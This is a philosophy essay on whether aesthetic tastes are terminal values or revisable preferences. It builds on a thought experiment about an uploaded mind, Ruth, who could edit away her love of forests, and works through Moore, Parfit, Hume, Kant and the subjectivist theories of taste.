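# Are Aesthetic Tastes Terminal Values or Revisable Preferences?

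## What does it mean to call a taste a terminal value?

An aesthetic taste is a person's lasting disposition to enjoy or admire some kinds of things more than others for how they look, sound or feel. People have tastes for baroque music, for bare concrete, or for mountains over gardens. A taste differs from a judgment that something is beautiful, since someone can grant that an opera is beautiful and still not want to listen to it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether one taste can be better than another. Economists disagree about whether tastes change at all, and psychologists have tried to measure how firmly people hold them. These disputes all raise the question of what sort of preference a taste is. A love of music or wild country might be one of the ends for which a person lives, or it might be something she could replace with another liking without real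 loss.

Suppose that engineers have copied the mind of a woman called Ruth into software. Ruth loves wild forests. Before she was copied, she walked in spruce woods most weekends and gave money to keep loggers out of them. She still gives the money, and she now walks in simulated woods. As software, she can also rewrite her own preferences, which she could never do before. One small change would end her love of forests. She would feel no pain and forget nothing, but a forest would interest her about as much as a car park. Whether she has any reason not to make the change depends on what kind of preference her love of forests is.

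### Three questions in one

A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final value, is something a person values for its own sake, whereas an instrumental value is something they value for what it leads to. If Ruth had cared about forests only because walking in them lowered her blood pressure, forests would have had instrumental value for her, and a pill with the same effect would have done just as well. A taste is a disposition, and the terminal value is whatever that disposition is aimed at, so calling Ruth's taste for forests a terminal value is shorthand for saying that she values forests, or time spent in them, for their own sake.

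A person may also have views about her own tastes. A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may wish he did not want cigarettes, and a concert-goer may wish she liked Schoenberg.

Psychologists also use the term "terminal value". Milton Rokeach's 1973 value survey asked people to rank eighteen terminal values by importance, including "a world of beauty". The *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* (2017), a university handout adapted from his work, explains the phrase as the beauty of nature and the arts, and lists pleasure separately. So Rokeach treated beauty as something people might value as an end in itself, alongside freedom, salvation and family security. He did not take "terminal" to mean "fixed", since he also ran experiments intended to shift people's rankings.

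A revisable preference is one that its holder could change and would not object to changing. Someone can hold such a preference and still value the thing for its own sake, so a taste can be both terminal and revisable. The question "terminal or revisable?" combines three separate questions, and there are everyday examples of every combination of answers.

| Does the holder value the thing for its own sake? | Could the holder change the preference? | Would the holder object to changing it? | An ordinary case |
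|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A cellist loves string quartets. She knows that a few years away from them would dull the love, and she takes care that this does not happen. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A man takes two sugars in his tea, purely for the taste. A month without sugar would cure him of it, and he would not mind. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A woman who grew up on the coast loves the smell of seaweed. Nothing she could do would shift this, and she would refuse if something could. |
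| Yes | No | No | A man has adored salted liquorice since childhood. He has tried to lose the taste and failed, and would let it go tomorrow. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A recovering drinker prefers cafés to pubs because cafés keep him sober. He could slip back, and he dreads it. |
| No | Yes | No | A commuter prefers the northern bus route because it is quicker. When the roadworks start she will prefer the southern one. |
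| No | No | Yes | A woman with a severe allergy prefers kitchens without nuts because nuts could kill her. While she knows this she cannot stop preferring them, and she would not want to. |
| No | No | No | A left-handed man prefers left-handed scissors because they cut straight for him. He cannot retrain his hand, and would gladly be rid of the need. |

The man who takes sugar in his tea has a taste that is both terminal and revisable. He drinks sweet tea for its own sake, and he would not mind losing the taste for it. The cellist also values something for its own sake and could lose her taste for it, but she guards against the loss. Both tastes are terminal, so that cannot explain why the two people respond differently to the prospect of losing them.

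Ruth's case assumes that she can change her taste. Suppose she also values forests for their own sake. She still may or may not have grounds to object to changing her taste. One possible ground is a second-order preference to be a person who loves forests. Her love of forests might also be a ground by itself, depending on exactly what she wants when she wants forests.

### Forests, or the experience of forests

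An object-directed preference is a preference that something in the world exist or go well, whether or not one experiences it. An experience-directed preference is a preference for having a certain kind of experience. Ruth may want old spruce forest to exist in Karelia, even though she will never go there again. Or she may want to experience the quiet, the green light and the smell of resin. In her old life, she could both walk in the forest and donate to protect it, so she didn't need to know which preference was stronger. Now a good enough simulation could give her every sensation she remembers even as the last real spruce forest burned, which would satisfy the second preference but not the first.

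The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore devised a case in which no one experiences the beauty. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with well-proportioned mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever can. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. He added that people would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful if they could achieve no greater good. He admitted that in any actual choice the effects on conscious beings would matter too, and that some of them would take priority, but his argument needed only one imaginable case in which beauty has value even though no one experiences it.

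Moore was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had held in *Methods of Ethics* that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in external nature that no human could ever contemplate. Sidgwick thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists independently of any mind. He conceded that a man may devote himself to producing beautiful things without thinking of the people who will look at them, much as one may care more about the growth of knowledge than about any particular person's having it. But he expected that most people, once the alternatives are clear, will hold that beauty is worth seeking only so far as it contributes to the happiness or excellence of human lives.

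Moore's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who imagines the beautiful world also imagines looking at it, so it is hard to be sure that their preference for it doesn't depend partly on the experience of seeing it. Moore himself weakened the claim in *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of the same book, where he wrote that the mere existence of beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the claim about the two worlds was among the most contested in the book, and Moore had implicitly given it up by 1912, in his *Ethics*.

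Sidgwick's retreat concerns what is good, but a person can want something that isn't good. Someone who would press a button to create the beautiful world rather than the ugly one, expecting never to see it or hear of it again, has an object-directed preference for beauty. Sidgwick could not deny that this preference exists, though he could think the person confused about what is worth having. His remark about the man who makes beautiful things comes close to describing such a preference.

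Many tastes are mixed. Many walkers, for example, want the forest to exist and also want to experience it themselves. Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery imaginable, wrongly believing it is real. He judged a universe containing only that person to be much worse than one in which the scenery existed, and he thought the missing scenery accounted for only part of the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses his reasoning as a sum. Let *a* be the moderate value of admiring contemplation alone, and *b* the tiny or zero value of a beautiful thing that exists. When a person contemplates a beautiful thing that exists and causes the contemplation, the total value is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is a sizeable value that belongs only to the whole. Ruth's simulated woods cannot satisfy the walkers' combined wish, but she is not deceived like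 the person in Moore's example, because she knows the woods are simulated. Moore ranked knowingly enjoying an imagined scene above being deceived and below encountering a real one.

### Valuing for its own sake, and value in itself

Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about where the goodness of beauty comes from, which is a separate question from whether people value beauty as an end. The standard pairing of "intrinsic" with "instrumental" value hides the difference. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the two questions in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983). Her distinction between final and instrumental goods concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. Her distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere. Pakaluk (2007) reproduces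 the passage in *Distinguished Distinctions* where she calls this "the location or source of the goodness". The opposite of "instrumental" is therefore "final" rather than "intrinsic".

So something can be valuable as an end and yet owe its value to a source outside itself. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who long for one will not accept a warmer plastic parka instead, so they do not want it merely to keep warm. Yet it is hard to believe that the coat would have any worth in a universe where nobody wanted coats. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, list Korsgaard among several philosophers who hold that some final values are not intrinsic, unlike philosophers in an older tradition, who saw no difference between the two. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, applied the point to the common claim among environmentalists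 that nature has intrinsic value.

Someone can love beauty for its own sake even if they believe that it depends on minds. For example, they can agree with Sidgwick that a forest has worth only because creatures like us can enjoy it, and still value the forest as more than a means to something else.

Korsgaard's scheme does not cover every case. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for its connection with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so his attitude fits neither of Korsgaard's ways of valuing. Loving a particular wood because one's grandfather planted it would be similar. Langton also separates valuing from having value more strictly than Korsgaard did. A child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value at all, so a strong taste for something does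 not show that the thing has value.

Tucker raises a deeper objection in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, which defends Moore's older picture. Tucker argues that an end is something a person can bring about, and that nobody can bring about a coat or a painting, only a state of affairs that involves it. If a painting's worth depends on someone seeing it, then the real end is the state in which the painting exists and someone sees it, and that state is valuable in itself. Korsgaard has since moved further from Moore, arguing in *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025) that whatever is good must be good for someone, so a world that no creature will ever inhabit cannot be good. Whichever view of value is right, Tucker's advice to write the conditions into the end is worth taking, because "Ruth wants forests" is too short a description of what she wants and may leave out an important condition.

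### Wanting something only for as long as one wants it

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observed that some desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises tonight may want this only if he will still feel like swimming then. If he no longer feels like it, he loses nothing by not swimming. Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions and fears. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, whether or not he goes on caring, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his wish will fade. Wishes about what happens after one's own death are clearer examples. A man who wants Venice to outlast him, and who expects to cease to exist when he dies, cannot want this only on condition that he still wants it at the time.

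Parfit also explained why so many desires are conditional. People often want a thing because they expect that getting it will satisfy them or that missing it will distress them, and neither will happen once the desire is gone. Most experience-directed tastes are like this. The man with the sugar wants sweet tea next year assuming he will still like it sweet. If he comes to like it bitter, getting sweet tea would not benefit him.

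The distinction between object-directed and experience-directed tastes only roughly matches the distinction between unconditional and conditional ones, so one can't be reliably inferred from the other. A householder may want his hall to stay green even while he is abroad, but only as long as he still likes green. His preference is object-directed and conditional. A young woman may want to feel awe in cathedrals when she is seventy, even if by then she no longer cares about feeling it. Her preference is experience-directed and unconditional.

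A more direct test is to ask whether someone wants a thing even if they later stop wanting it. Parfit supposes that for fifty years he has paid into a fund for preserving Venice, and that his two strongest desires have been that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. He wants these things even if he later stops wanting them, so the desires are unconditional. He then supposes that he loses them, because of a new passion in the 1984 printing and a change in his tastes in architecture in a later one, and asks whether he still has a reason to pay. A theory on which each person should fulfil the desires of a whole life, counting both their strength and how long they last, may imply that it would be irrational to stop, even though he no longer has the slightest wish to go on. Parfit expected this conclusion to embarrass the theory's defenders, and it is hard to accept. An unconditional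 desire seems to give its holder a reason to act mainly while they still have it, which for Ruth means before she touches the switch.

Suppose someone wants to walk in forests only for as long as she enjoys it. Switching off her enjoyment would not frustrate that wish, because the wish would end with the enjoyment. She would lose a source of pleasure, which is a reason to replace it with another but no special reason to keep this one. Her walks were still terminal values while she enjoyed them.

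If she wants the forests to stand whether or not she goes on caring about them, she has a reason to leave the switch alone, because she would probably stop donating once she no longer cared. The same reasoning appears in arguments about whether any mind able to rewrite its preferences would choose to keep them. But it holds only to the extent that the forests need her. If a well-endowed trust took over their protection, she could stop loving them without leaving them worse off.

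## Can a taste be mistaken? The answers of Hume and Kant

Even if the forests no longer need her, Ruth may have another reason to keep her love of them. Perhaps forests really are beautiful, and a person who feels nothing in one is missing something. Losing the taste would then be more like going colour-blind than giving up sugar in tea. That makes sense only if a taste can be mistaken, and David Hume and Immanuel Kant both thought that, in a way, it can. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), based this view on the agreement of good critics. Kant, in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), based it on mental powers that all human beings share.

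### Milton and Ogilby

Hume wrote his essay on taste in a hurry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn an essay on suicide and another on the immortality of the soul from a planned book, and his publisher then told him that the book was too thin to sell. The essay he wrote to lengthen the book centers on two common opinions that seem to contradict each other.

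One view is that there is no point in arguing about taste. An opinion refers to something outside itself, so only one of a thousand different opinions on the same matter can be true. But a thousand readers can have different feelings about a poem without any of them being wrong, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view "all sentiment is right", and looking for the real beauty of a thing is as fruitless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter.

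The other opinion is that some rankings are absurd. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century mapmaker who also translated Virgil and Homer into English verse. Hume wrote that anyone who ranked him level with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In his view, people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, with the essayist Joseph Addison, but few critics today would agree.

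Hume agreed that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object, so he could not settle the conflict by saying that beauty is a property of Milton's verse. Ogilby's admirer therefore believes nothing false, but the admirer's capacity to respond can be faulty. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a man with jaundice does not trust his eyes about colour. People call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight a thing's true colour, even if they think colour exists only in the mind. Hume wanted a similar standard of health for taste, and he found evidence for one in the history of literature. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased them in Paris and London, despite every change of religion, government and language. Hume inferred that certain qualities please people because of how human minds work, and that when such a quality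 fails to please someone, something is interfering with their response.

### The key in the barrel

Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what gets in the way. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste the wine from a large barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. The other drinkers laugh at them both, but when they empty the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

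The drinkers who laughed were not wrong that they enjoyed the wine, but they had failed to notice something in it. Hume called the ability to notice every ingredient, however faint, delicacy of taste. He added that the kinsmen would have had the more delicate taste even if nobody had ever emptied the barrel and found the key that let them prove it.

In Hume's story, a key found at the bottom of a barrel proved two wine tasters right. A poem contains no such proof, so Hume needed another way to show a bad critic his mistake. He proposed general rules of composition, which critics arrive at by observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages. An opponent can start from a principle the bad critic already accepts, because he has felt its effect in works he enjoys, and show him that it also applies to a passage where he felt nothing. Hume thought the critic must then conclude that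 the fault lies in himself.

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, gives the modern example of two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that the far hand of a disciple with outstretched arms is much too large. The other had not noticed this, and admits it. After several such exchanges, he would do well to grant that his companion has the more delicate taste. Hume says he "must" grant this, but Windsor thinks that is too strong because the rules have exceptions. An outsized hand is a flaw in an Italian baroque painting but may not be one in a cubist painting.

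Delicacy is one of five marks of what Hume called a true judge, along with practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. Without practice, a person's first impression of a work is hurried and confused. Without comparison, he will admire the coarsest painting, because even that has some bright colour and some likeness to life. A prejudiced critic cannot take up the point of view for which the work was made, and may judge a speech to an ancient audience as though it were addressed to him. A critic who lacks good sense cannot see how the parts of a work fit together or whether they serve its purpose. Few people have all five marks, and Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

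The method suits books and paintings better than forests. Hume wrote in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hume) that the fine arts often require much reasoning before a person can feel the proper sentiment, and that argument can correct a false liking. He thought that natural beauty mostly pleases at first sight, and that no reasoning can help when it doesn't. If he was right, nobody could have argued Ruth into loving forests.

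### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume allowed two sources of difference in taste for which he blamed no one. One is temperament, which changes with age. A reader of twenty may love Ovid best, because Ovid writes about love affairs. At forty he may prefer Horace, who reflects on how to live, and at fifty perhaps the historian Tacitus. Hume wrote that people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, because their temperaments are alike. He called such preferences innocent and unavoidable, and said that no standard could decide between them. The reader who moves from Ovid to Horace has not discovered that he was wrong about Ovid, and Hume did not suggest that he should have resisted the change.

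The other source is the customs of one's age and country. Readers find it hard to like old stories in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners. French and English audiences did not enjoy Terence's comedy *Andria*, because the woman at the center of the plot never comes on stage. A learned reader can make allowances for these differences, but most people cannot.

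Hume considered a poem flawed if it described cruelty without any sign of disapproval, and he did not excuse this as a quaint custom. He wrote that a man who is confident of his moral standard is right to guard it and will not twist his feelings to please any writer. This is the nearest Hume comes to saying that a person should hold on to a response, and his reason is moral.

If temperament and custom leave room for blameless differences, true judges will presumably differ too, which makes it unclear what their joint verdict could be. The philosopher Malcolm Budd accused Hume of "blithe optimism" about how far such judges would agree. James Shelley, in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges* (2013), defended Hume by arguing that true judges, as Hume defines them, can never disagree, and that the long survival of great works shows they will agree often enough to provide a standard. *The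 Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the blameless differences, not because the judges converge.

The 2024 reading fits the passage about Ovid, Horace and Tacitus more easily, and it can still leave a standard that decides some cases. Suppose that one work counts as better than another only when every true judge ranks it higher. Judges aged twenty, forty and fifty will put the three Roman authors in different orders, so the standard leaves those three unranked. All of them put Milton above Ogilby, so Milton is better. Such a ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, would let Hume say, as he wanted to, both that a reader can be mistaken about Ogilby and that no reader is mistaken in loving Ovid best.

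### Can anyone find the true judges?

Hume's critics have long complained that he argues in a circle. Peter Kivy, whom Windsor quotes, set out the complaint in three steps in 1967: good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works of art. If that is all Hume offers, a lover of Ogilby can defend his taste against any objection by choosing judges who share it.

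Kivy thought that Hume could mostly escape the circle, since one can find out whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice without mentioning art. He suggested that delicacy of taste could also show itself outside art, in a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor doubts this. Hume recommended a delicate taste as a comfort to people whose delicate feelings make them suffer, which suggests that many of them lacked it. Jeffrey Wieand argued that the circle shows at most that nobody can identify the true judges, not that none exist. But a standard that nobody can find is useless in a dispute, and Windsor adds that people would also have no reason to believe in it.

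Windsor's own solution starts with works that have lasted. Homer counts as good because readers in many ages and countries have admired him, and we can know this before identifying any true judge. Critics draw the rules of composition from works like his. We can then use those rules to identify people with delicate taste, who can judge new works to which no rule neatly applies. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the account is not circular.

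This answers the logical complaint, but it relies heavily on the test of time. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the recovery to one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it does not matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts. That is a fair point, but if critics, publishers and schools largely decide which works people get to see, lasting admiration may partly reflect their decisions. Hume's confidence that Addison was a better writer than Bunyan is also a reason for caution about how long the test has to run.

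Hume defended these five marks by saying that everyone agrees they are valuable. Windsor is less sure, because some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense, and the critic Clement Greenberg deliberately avoided studying a painting for long before judging it. Windsor proposes that Hume's theory should allow for many separate "worlds" of taste, each with its own admired works and marks of a good judge. Someone could then be a bad judge of techno by the standards of people who know techno, but there may be no standard by which preferring techno to Terence is a mistake.

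### Why a contented person should want better taste

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson thought the real problem, rather than the circle, was why the true judges' verdict should matter to anyone else. Thomas Kinkade painted glowing cottages that sold in great numbers and that critics mostly despised. Even if true judges exist and anyone can find them, a man who is happy with his Kinkade can ask why he should care that they enjoy different pictures.

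Levinson's answer also begins with works that have passed the test of time. If a work has moved so many different people for so long, it can probably give an unusually rewarding experience. True judges are people who can fully appreciate such works, so they are good guides to other works that offer similar experiences. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson, treats the standard as a kind of prediction, which people want because they want to know which works will please them most. On this view, the man with the Kinkade should listen to the judges because they can help him find works that would please him more.

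This gives him a reason to revise his taste, but only if he wants more rewarding experiences and thinks them worth the trouble of training. If he keeps the picture because his late wife chose it, the judges' verdict gives him no reason to change. Training also has a drawback that Hume himself described. A person used to the best work feels pain at much worse work, so if he learns to love Caravaggio, he may no longer be able to enjoy pictures of cottages. Hume conceded that a very delicate palate for food can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends, but he insisted that a delicate taste for beauty is always desirable because it is the source of the finest and most innocent pleasures. He did not weigh those pleasures against the ones its owner gives up.

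In a later article, Levinson also worried that if everyone succeeded in becoming a true judge, they might all end up with the same taste, and no one's taste would be distinctly their own. He offered several solutions, but *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that they fail and that the problem may not be genuine.

Hume's blameless differences remove at least some of the worry. Two well-trained readers may agree that Ovid and Tacitus are both great writers and still differ in taste, with one of them preferring to read Ovid. Improving people's taste would mainly remove likings that depend on not noticing something, such as a liking for a picture whose clumsy drawing one has never seen. People are often fond of such likings, but it is hard to mourn them as part of anyone's character.

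### Canary wine and the palace

Kant read Hume's essay in translation and shared its starting point, that a judgment of beauty rests on a feeling of pleasure and cannot be proved. But he thought that people who call something beautiful are claiming more than any number of experienced critics could establish.

Kant began by separating the beautiful from the agreeable, which is whatever pleases the senses. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will not mind if a friend tells him to say "agreeable to me" instead. One person likes the sound of wind instruments and another prefers strings, and it would be silly for either to call the other wrong. Kant thought it would be just as silly to call a building or a poem "beautiful for me". If it pleases only the speaker, he should not call it beautiful. Someone who calls it beautiful speaks for everyone, and he thinks that people who disagree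 lack taste.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) places judgments of beauty between reports of liking wine and statements about the physical world. They rest on a person's own response, as reports of liking do, yet they can be right or wrong, like statements about the physical world. It is difficult to see how one judgment can do both.

Kant's explanation starts with the kind of pleasure involved. Someone asked whether a palace is beautiful might reply that they dislike things built only to be stared at, that the best thing in Paris is the cookshops, or, like Rousseau, that the rich waste the people's sweat on such buildings. They might add that on a desert island, with a comfortable hut, they would not bother to wish for a palace even if wishing were enough to produce it. Kant was willing to grant all of this, but pointed out that none of it answers the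 question, which is whether merely looking at the palace gives pleasure, however little one cares whether it exists. He called this kind of pleasure disinterested, meaning that it neither comes from wanting the thing nor depends on getting it.

Kant then argued that a person who notices that her pleasure serves none of her desires can find no private cause for it, and so must suppose that it rests on something she shares with everyone. But a pleasure that serves no desire can still have a private cause. A woman may enjoy a melody without wanting anything from it, yet enjoy it only because it resembles the songs her mother sang. To show that everyone shares the source of the pleasure, Kant needed to say what that source is.

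### From a private pleasure to a demand on everyone

Kant's answer was the free play of two mental powers, imagination and understanding. In his theory of knowledge, imagination gathers what the senses supply into a single whole, and understanding brings that whole under a concept. When someone sees that a tile is green and square, her imagination has put the tile together according to the rules that the concepts *green* and *square* provide. With a beautiful thing, the two powers work together in the same general way, but no particular concept directs them. A person looking at a spray of leaves may find that its parts belong together without being able to say what rule they follow. She feels pleasure, and may go on looking because the activity sustains itself.

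Kant used this to defend the demand that others agree. A simplified version of his argument, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, has four steps.

1. People can rightly expect one another to agree that the tile is green and square.
2. They could not expect this unless everyone had the powers of mind that such knowledge requires, working together in the same way.
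3. Pleasure in beauty comes from those same powers, working in harmony without a concept.
4. So a person who feels this pleasure can rightly expect everyone else to feel it too.

In the fourth step, Kant meant that others *ought* to agree, not that they will, so a survey of what people enjoy could neither support the claim nor refute it. The claim relies on a capacity to judge by feeling that everyone shares, which Kant called a common sense. He distinguished it from ordinary good sense, which works with concepts.

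Kant thought that people can still be mistaken, and that they often take charm or emotion for beauty. For example, they may call a single violin note beautiful because the sound is sweet. A person who does this has a real pleasure and a real liking for violins, but she is wrong to claim that everyone should share her private pleasure.

### Would everything be beautiful?

Many of Kant's readers have found a gap between the third step and the fourth. If free play occurs whenever anyone recognises an object, then everything anyone recognises is beautiful. If it occurs only with some objects, then it requires more than the powers used in recognition, and the fact that everyone has those powers does not show that everyone will feel the pleasure.

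One defender, Theodore Gracyk, accepts that for Kant every object can be found beautiful. That saves the argument but makes it useless for ranking Milton above Ogilby. Most other defenders say that only some objects produce free play. Henry Allison argues that Kant meant to show only that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general, not to guarantee any particular demand. Other commentators reply, with some justification, that this is too little, because a person standing in a spruce wood wants to know whether she may demand agreement about *this* wood.

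Kant's discussion of common sense partly helps here. He says that imagination and understanding fit together in different proportions for different objects, and that one proportion is best for knowledge in general. Most objects do not produce that proportion, which explains why not everything is beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant reports that some commentators think this version of the argument succeeds where the official one fails. But Kant would still have to show that the same wood produces the best proportion in every mind, since two people can both be good at recognising trees even if the wood produces that proportion in only one of them.

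Other defenders draw on Kant's theory of art, which introduces aesthetic ideas, products of the imagination that give people more to think about than any concept can capture. Liu (2025), in *Kant on the Aesthetic Idea in Judgment and Creation*, argues that beautiful natural things express such ideas as well as works of art do, and that the ideas can guide a judgment without ending the free play because they never settle into definite knowledge. Different people would then have something in common to respond to. For nature, Liu relies mainly on Kant's "normal idea" of a species, an average figure that the mind forms after seeing many of its members. But Kant wrote that such a figure pleases because it is correct, not because it is beautiful, so it is an awkward basis for the beauty of a forest.

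None of these replies fully closes the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on aesthetic judgment concludes that Kant asked the right question even if his solution fails. People treat some responses to beauty as better than others, and someone still has to explain what entitles them to.

### Who counts as everyone

Even if the argument works, it applies only to certain kinds of mind. Kant wrote that agreeable things please animals as well as people, that what is good matters to every rational being, and that beauty exists only for beings who are both animal and rational. A spirit without senses could know what is good but would find nothing beautiful. "Everyone" therefore means everyone who knows the world by combining sense with concepts.

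The change Ruth is considering would not affect that combination. She would recognise trees exactly as before but feel nothing about them. Kant's demand would still apply to her, and she would show a lack of taste if she declared the forest dull. But she could satisfy the demand while giving no thought to loggers, because a person can judge a thing beautiful without caring whether it exists. Kant treated caring that beautiful natural things exist as a separate matter, with its own connection to morality.

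Suppose Ruth made a more drastic change and rebuilt her perception so that she took in a forest as a table of species, positions and volumes, and never combined them into a single view. She would then be in the same position as the spirit. She would not be wrong about the forest's beauty, because Kant's demand applies only to beings with the human kind of imagination and understanding. It does not require them to keep those faculties.

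Ruth might also make an intermediate change, keeping both powers but retuning them so that they fall into free play over bare concrete and never over spruce. Kant held that taste needs the same proportion between the powers as ordinary sound understanding does. If so, she could not retune her taste without damaging her grasp of everyday objects. That seems unlikely, because people who are equally good at recognising buildings disagree about which ones are beautiful. Kant could answer that some of them are confusing charm with beauty, but he gives no independent way to tell which people are doing so.

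Kant also left open whether the common sense is a natural capacity or one that reason requires people to develop by bringing their feelings into harmony. If it has yet to be developed, agreement about beauty is a goal, and a person who could edit her own feelings would have an unusually direct way of reaching it.

### Revising a taste and refusing a verdict

Kant would probably have disliked that shortcut, given what he says about borrowed opinions. A man might be bored by Beethoven's late quartets although everyone whose ear he respects loves them. For Hume, their agreement is strong evidence that the fault lies in him. He has a reason to listen more, compare the quartets with other music, and let a better judge point out what he has missed, in the hope that he will come to enjoy them.

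Kant allows the same man to doubt his own judgment. Someone who sees a forest in the distance where everybody else sees a town will wonder about his eyesight, and the listener may likewise wonder whether he has heard enough music, and may listen again. But neither a hundred voices praising the quartets nor the rules of famous critics can make him agree inwardly, and he should not call the quartets beautiful until he feels the pleasure himself. Kant compares him to a diner who is told that every ingredient of a dish is wholesome and delicious, but who still has to taste it.

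Like Kant, Hume thought that beauty has to be felt, and he wanted the listener to end up enjoying the music, not reciting other people's praise of it. They differ over what the listener should conclude before he enjoys it. Hume lets him infer from the judges' response that his own is defective, while Kant says that other people's unfavourable judgment can make him examine his own carefully but can never convince him that it is wrong.

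Both also describe people who lose a taste they once had, and neither blames them for it. Kant's example is a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public or his friends say. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he changes his mind of his own accord. Hume's reader comes to prefer Horace to Ovid. Hume thought that a delicate taste is always worth having, which is a reason to keep noticing things, but the reader can do that with either poet. If Ruth switched off her love of forests, she might become a worse judge of them, but neither Hume nor Kant says that she is obliged to remain a good one.

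## Is taste only a fact about the person who has it?

Hume and Kant both began with the judge's feeling, then looked for something that would make one person's feeling a better guide to beauty than another's. Subjectivists about taste think they should have stopped at the feeling. In their view, a judgment of beauty only reports or expresses the judge's own response, so no such judgment is correct for everyone. Many people find this obvious, and some conclude that if Ruth's love of forests is only a fact about Ruth, she can't have much reason to protect that love.

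Subjectivists disagree about what people are doing when they call something beautiful. Suppose Ruth and her brother Daniel are standing above a valley. She says, "This valley is beautiful," and he says it isn't.

### Four readings of one sentence

On the simplest subjectivist view, Ruth's sentence means roughly "I enjoy looking at this valley", and it is true if she does. Daniel's answer means that he doesn't enjoy it, which may also be true, so the two have not disagreed. This fits poorly with how people talk. If Ruth had said she was hungry, Daniel would not have answered "No, you're wrong" just because he had eaten. People also distinguish between liking something and thinking it beautiful. A man may be fond of a plastic snow globe and still admit that it is ugly.

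Someone who reports only her own liking can hardly ever be mistaken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on aesthetic judgment, the philosopher Nick Zangwill uses this point against people who treat judgments of beauty as such reports because doing so sounds tolerant. He argues that only someone who thinks a judgment of beauty can be wrong can modestly admit that her own might be.

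On A. J. Ayer's view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ruth states no fact, not even one about herself. A person can say that she is bored or she can yawn, and only the statement can be true or false. For Ayer, calling a valley beautiful is more like yawning, because it expresses a feeling and invites other people to share it. Ruth and Daniel still clash, because their attitudes conflict and each may try to change the other's. Ayer thought that critics also try to change people's attitudes when they point to features of a work and express their feelings about them.

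Peter Geach raised a problem for this account in the 1960s. Daniel can say, "If this valley is beautiful, the council shouldn't build a road through it," while feeling nothing about the valley. Ruth can add that it is beautiful and conclude that the council shouldn't build the road. Her reasoning is valid only if "beautiful" means the same in both sentences, but Ayer explained the word's meaning by the feeling it expresses, and Daniel isn't expressing that feeling. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, replied that Daniel's sentence expresses disapproval of anyone who admires the valley and still favours the road. Philosophers still disagree about whether this explains why Ruth's reasoning is valid.

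In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel described disagreements in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither is mistaken. This is possible if truth depends on a taste as well as on how the world is. The claim that the valley is beautiful is then true relative to Ruth's taste and false relative to Daniel's, although it is the same claim about the same valley. Similarly, "It is raining" can be true at noon and false at midnight without changing its meaning.

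John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), defended another version, on which the taste that counts is that of whoever is assessing the claim, not necessarily that of the person who made it. Suppose Ruth called the valley ugly at twelve, and her taste has since changed. On Kölbel's view, the child judged correctly by the taste she had, whereas on MacFarlane's, the adult Ruth can go by her present taste, say that the child was wrong, and take the judgment back.

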